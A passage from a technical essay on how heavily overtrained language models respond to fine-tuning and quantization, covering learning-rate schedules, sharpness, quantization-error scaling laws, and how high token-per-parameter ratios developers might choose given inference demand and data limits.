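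Their argument depends on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their current values. Training with a learning rate of η cannot easily settle where the sharpness is above about 2/η, because each step overshoots. Halving the learning rate doubles that limit, so the model can settle into a narrower valley. Its loss is lower there, but any later change to the parameters does more harm.

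OLMo-1B's learning rate fell as training went on, so its later checkpoints had been trained on more text and at a lower rate. These two effects can be separated in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only near the end. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations by about the same amount throughout the constant phase. Both this change and forgetting increased sharply when the rate began to fall.

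The learning rate may not fully explain the sensitivity, though. When Springer and colleagues trained small models, they lowered the rate to zero by the end of every run, and sensitivity still grew with the amount of training text. Rofin and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

If the learning rate is the main cause, developers can address it without training on less text. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models with a learning rate that stayed constant after a short warm-up. These models could perform worse after pre-training than models trained with the usual decaying rate, but they were consistently better after fine-tuning, even when overtrained. Rofin and colleagues recommend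 fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that still teaches the new task. They also point to work on limiting sharpness during pre-training, the approach taken in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026).

Another remedy is to shift gradually from the pre-training task to the fine-tuning task. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) found that this reduced the damage. Separately, they found that mixing some pre-training text into the fine-tuning data also reduced it.

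Fine-tuning problems therefore seem to be a reason to try changing the training recipe before cutting tokens. The Train-to-Test experiments also suggest this, since fine-tuning lowered the recommended ratio only slightly.

### Compressing heavily trained models

Developers also cut the cost of inference through quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, so that the model takes up less memory and chips can read it faster. Overtraining serves the same purpose, and Sardana and colleagues assumed in their dollar calculation that a developer would do both. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that the two can work against each other.

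They trained models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, reaching almost 900 tokens per parameter, then quantized them and measured how much the loss rose. The increase fits the formula

δ = C_T × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ_post)

where P is the number of bits and the other constants come from the fit. The exponents γ_D and γ_N are similar, so the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies it by the same factor.

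Extra text still reduces the text penalty B/D^β, but it also increases δ. The two effects cancel at a token count D* that satisfies

D*^(γ_D + β) = βB × N^γ_N × e^(P/γ_post) / (γ_D × C_T)

Beyond D*, more training makes the quantized model worse. D* rises with model size and exponentially with the number of bits, so a ratio that is harmful at 3 bits may be harmless at 6. The loss did rise with more text in the team's smallest models when they were stored at the lowest precision. Quantization did less harm to models trained at low precision.

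*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and extrapolated the trend to models trained on 100 trillion tokens. But the Pythia models, one of its main sources of data, were trained on only 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping tested the claim on much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. Again, the learning rate seemed to matter more than the amount of text. SmolLM3's quantization error rose early, stayed fairly flat for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and jumped when the rate fell. By the end of the constant phase, the model had seen about 3,300 tokens per parameter, well past the ratio at which OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning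 began to decline.

In controlled experiments, the team also trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens, or 75 to 625 tokens per parameter. The quantization error ended up about the same each time. When the team repeated the experiment of Kumar and colleagues with a gradually falling learning rate, it reproduced their result. With a constant rate and a short decline at the end, the damage grew more slowly as the amount of text increased for a 70-million-parameter model, and did not grow for a 160-million-parameter model.

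Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also criticise *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* for using checkpoints from partway through a run. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar mistake in 2020.

Raising the learning rate and averaging the parameters of several checkpoints each reduced quantization error. The larger study therefore weakens the case for a fixed limit on tokens per parameter. The problem remains, however, because most developers still lower the learning rate to get the best pre-training loss.

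### How high a ratio developers would choose

The fall in loss sets no fixed ceiling, but it does make high ratios depend on heavy use. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the condition for the lowest lifetime compute gives the number of inference tokens at which each ratio becomes the best choice:

| Tokens per parameter | Training tokens | Inference tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,875 | 15 trillion | 190 trillion |
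| 3,750 | 30 trillion | 515 trillion |
| 10,000 | 80 trillion | 2,100 trillion |

Raising the ratio by a factor of 5.3 requires 11 times as much use. If an inference token takes as much compute as a training token, instead of a third as much, the required use falls to a third of these figures. A large provider might well reach these figures with a popular small model. The figures also apply only if all the training text is new, since repeated text would improve the model less.

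Fine-tuning could lower the preferred ratio for a model of about a billion parameters to about 2,500 tokens per parameter, if its developer uses an ordinary schedule and fine-tunes aggressively. There is no good evidence that larger models have a limit at that ratio. Quantization matters mostly to developers who want to store parameters in 3 or 4 bits. They may do better with a somewhat larger model trained on less text, but the ratio at which this happens depends on both the learning rate and the number of bits.

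None of this would stop a flagship model's developer from going well beyond current ratios. Raising DeepSeek-V4 Pro's 673 tokens per active parameter to 2,500 with the same compute would take 1.9 times as much text and bring exhaustion of the stock forward by another nine months. Raising it to 10,000 would bring exhaustion forward by about a year and a half. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, even 2,500 tokens per parameter comes to 250 trillion tokens, most of the effective stock in 2024. The developer of a model that large would probably run short of text before finding out whether the ratio did any harm.

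The main experiments on fine-tuning and quantization used dense models, so it is unclear how their ratios apply to mixture-of-experts models. If sensitivity to fine-tuning and quantization depends on total parameters, as the damage from repeated text seems to, the relevant ratio for DeepSeek-V4 Pro is only 21 tokens per parameter, far below the range where anyone has found harm.
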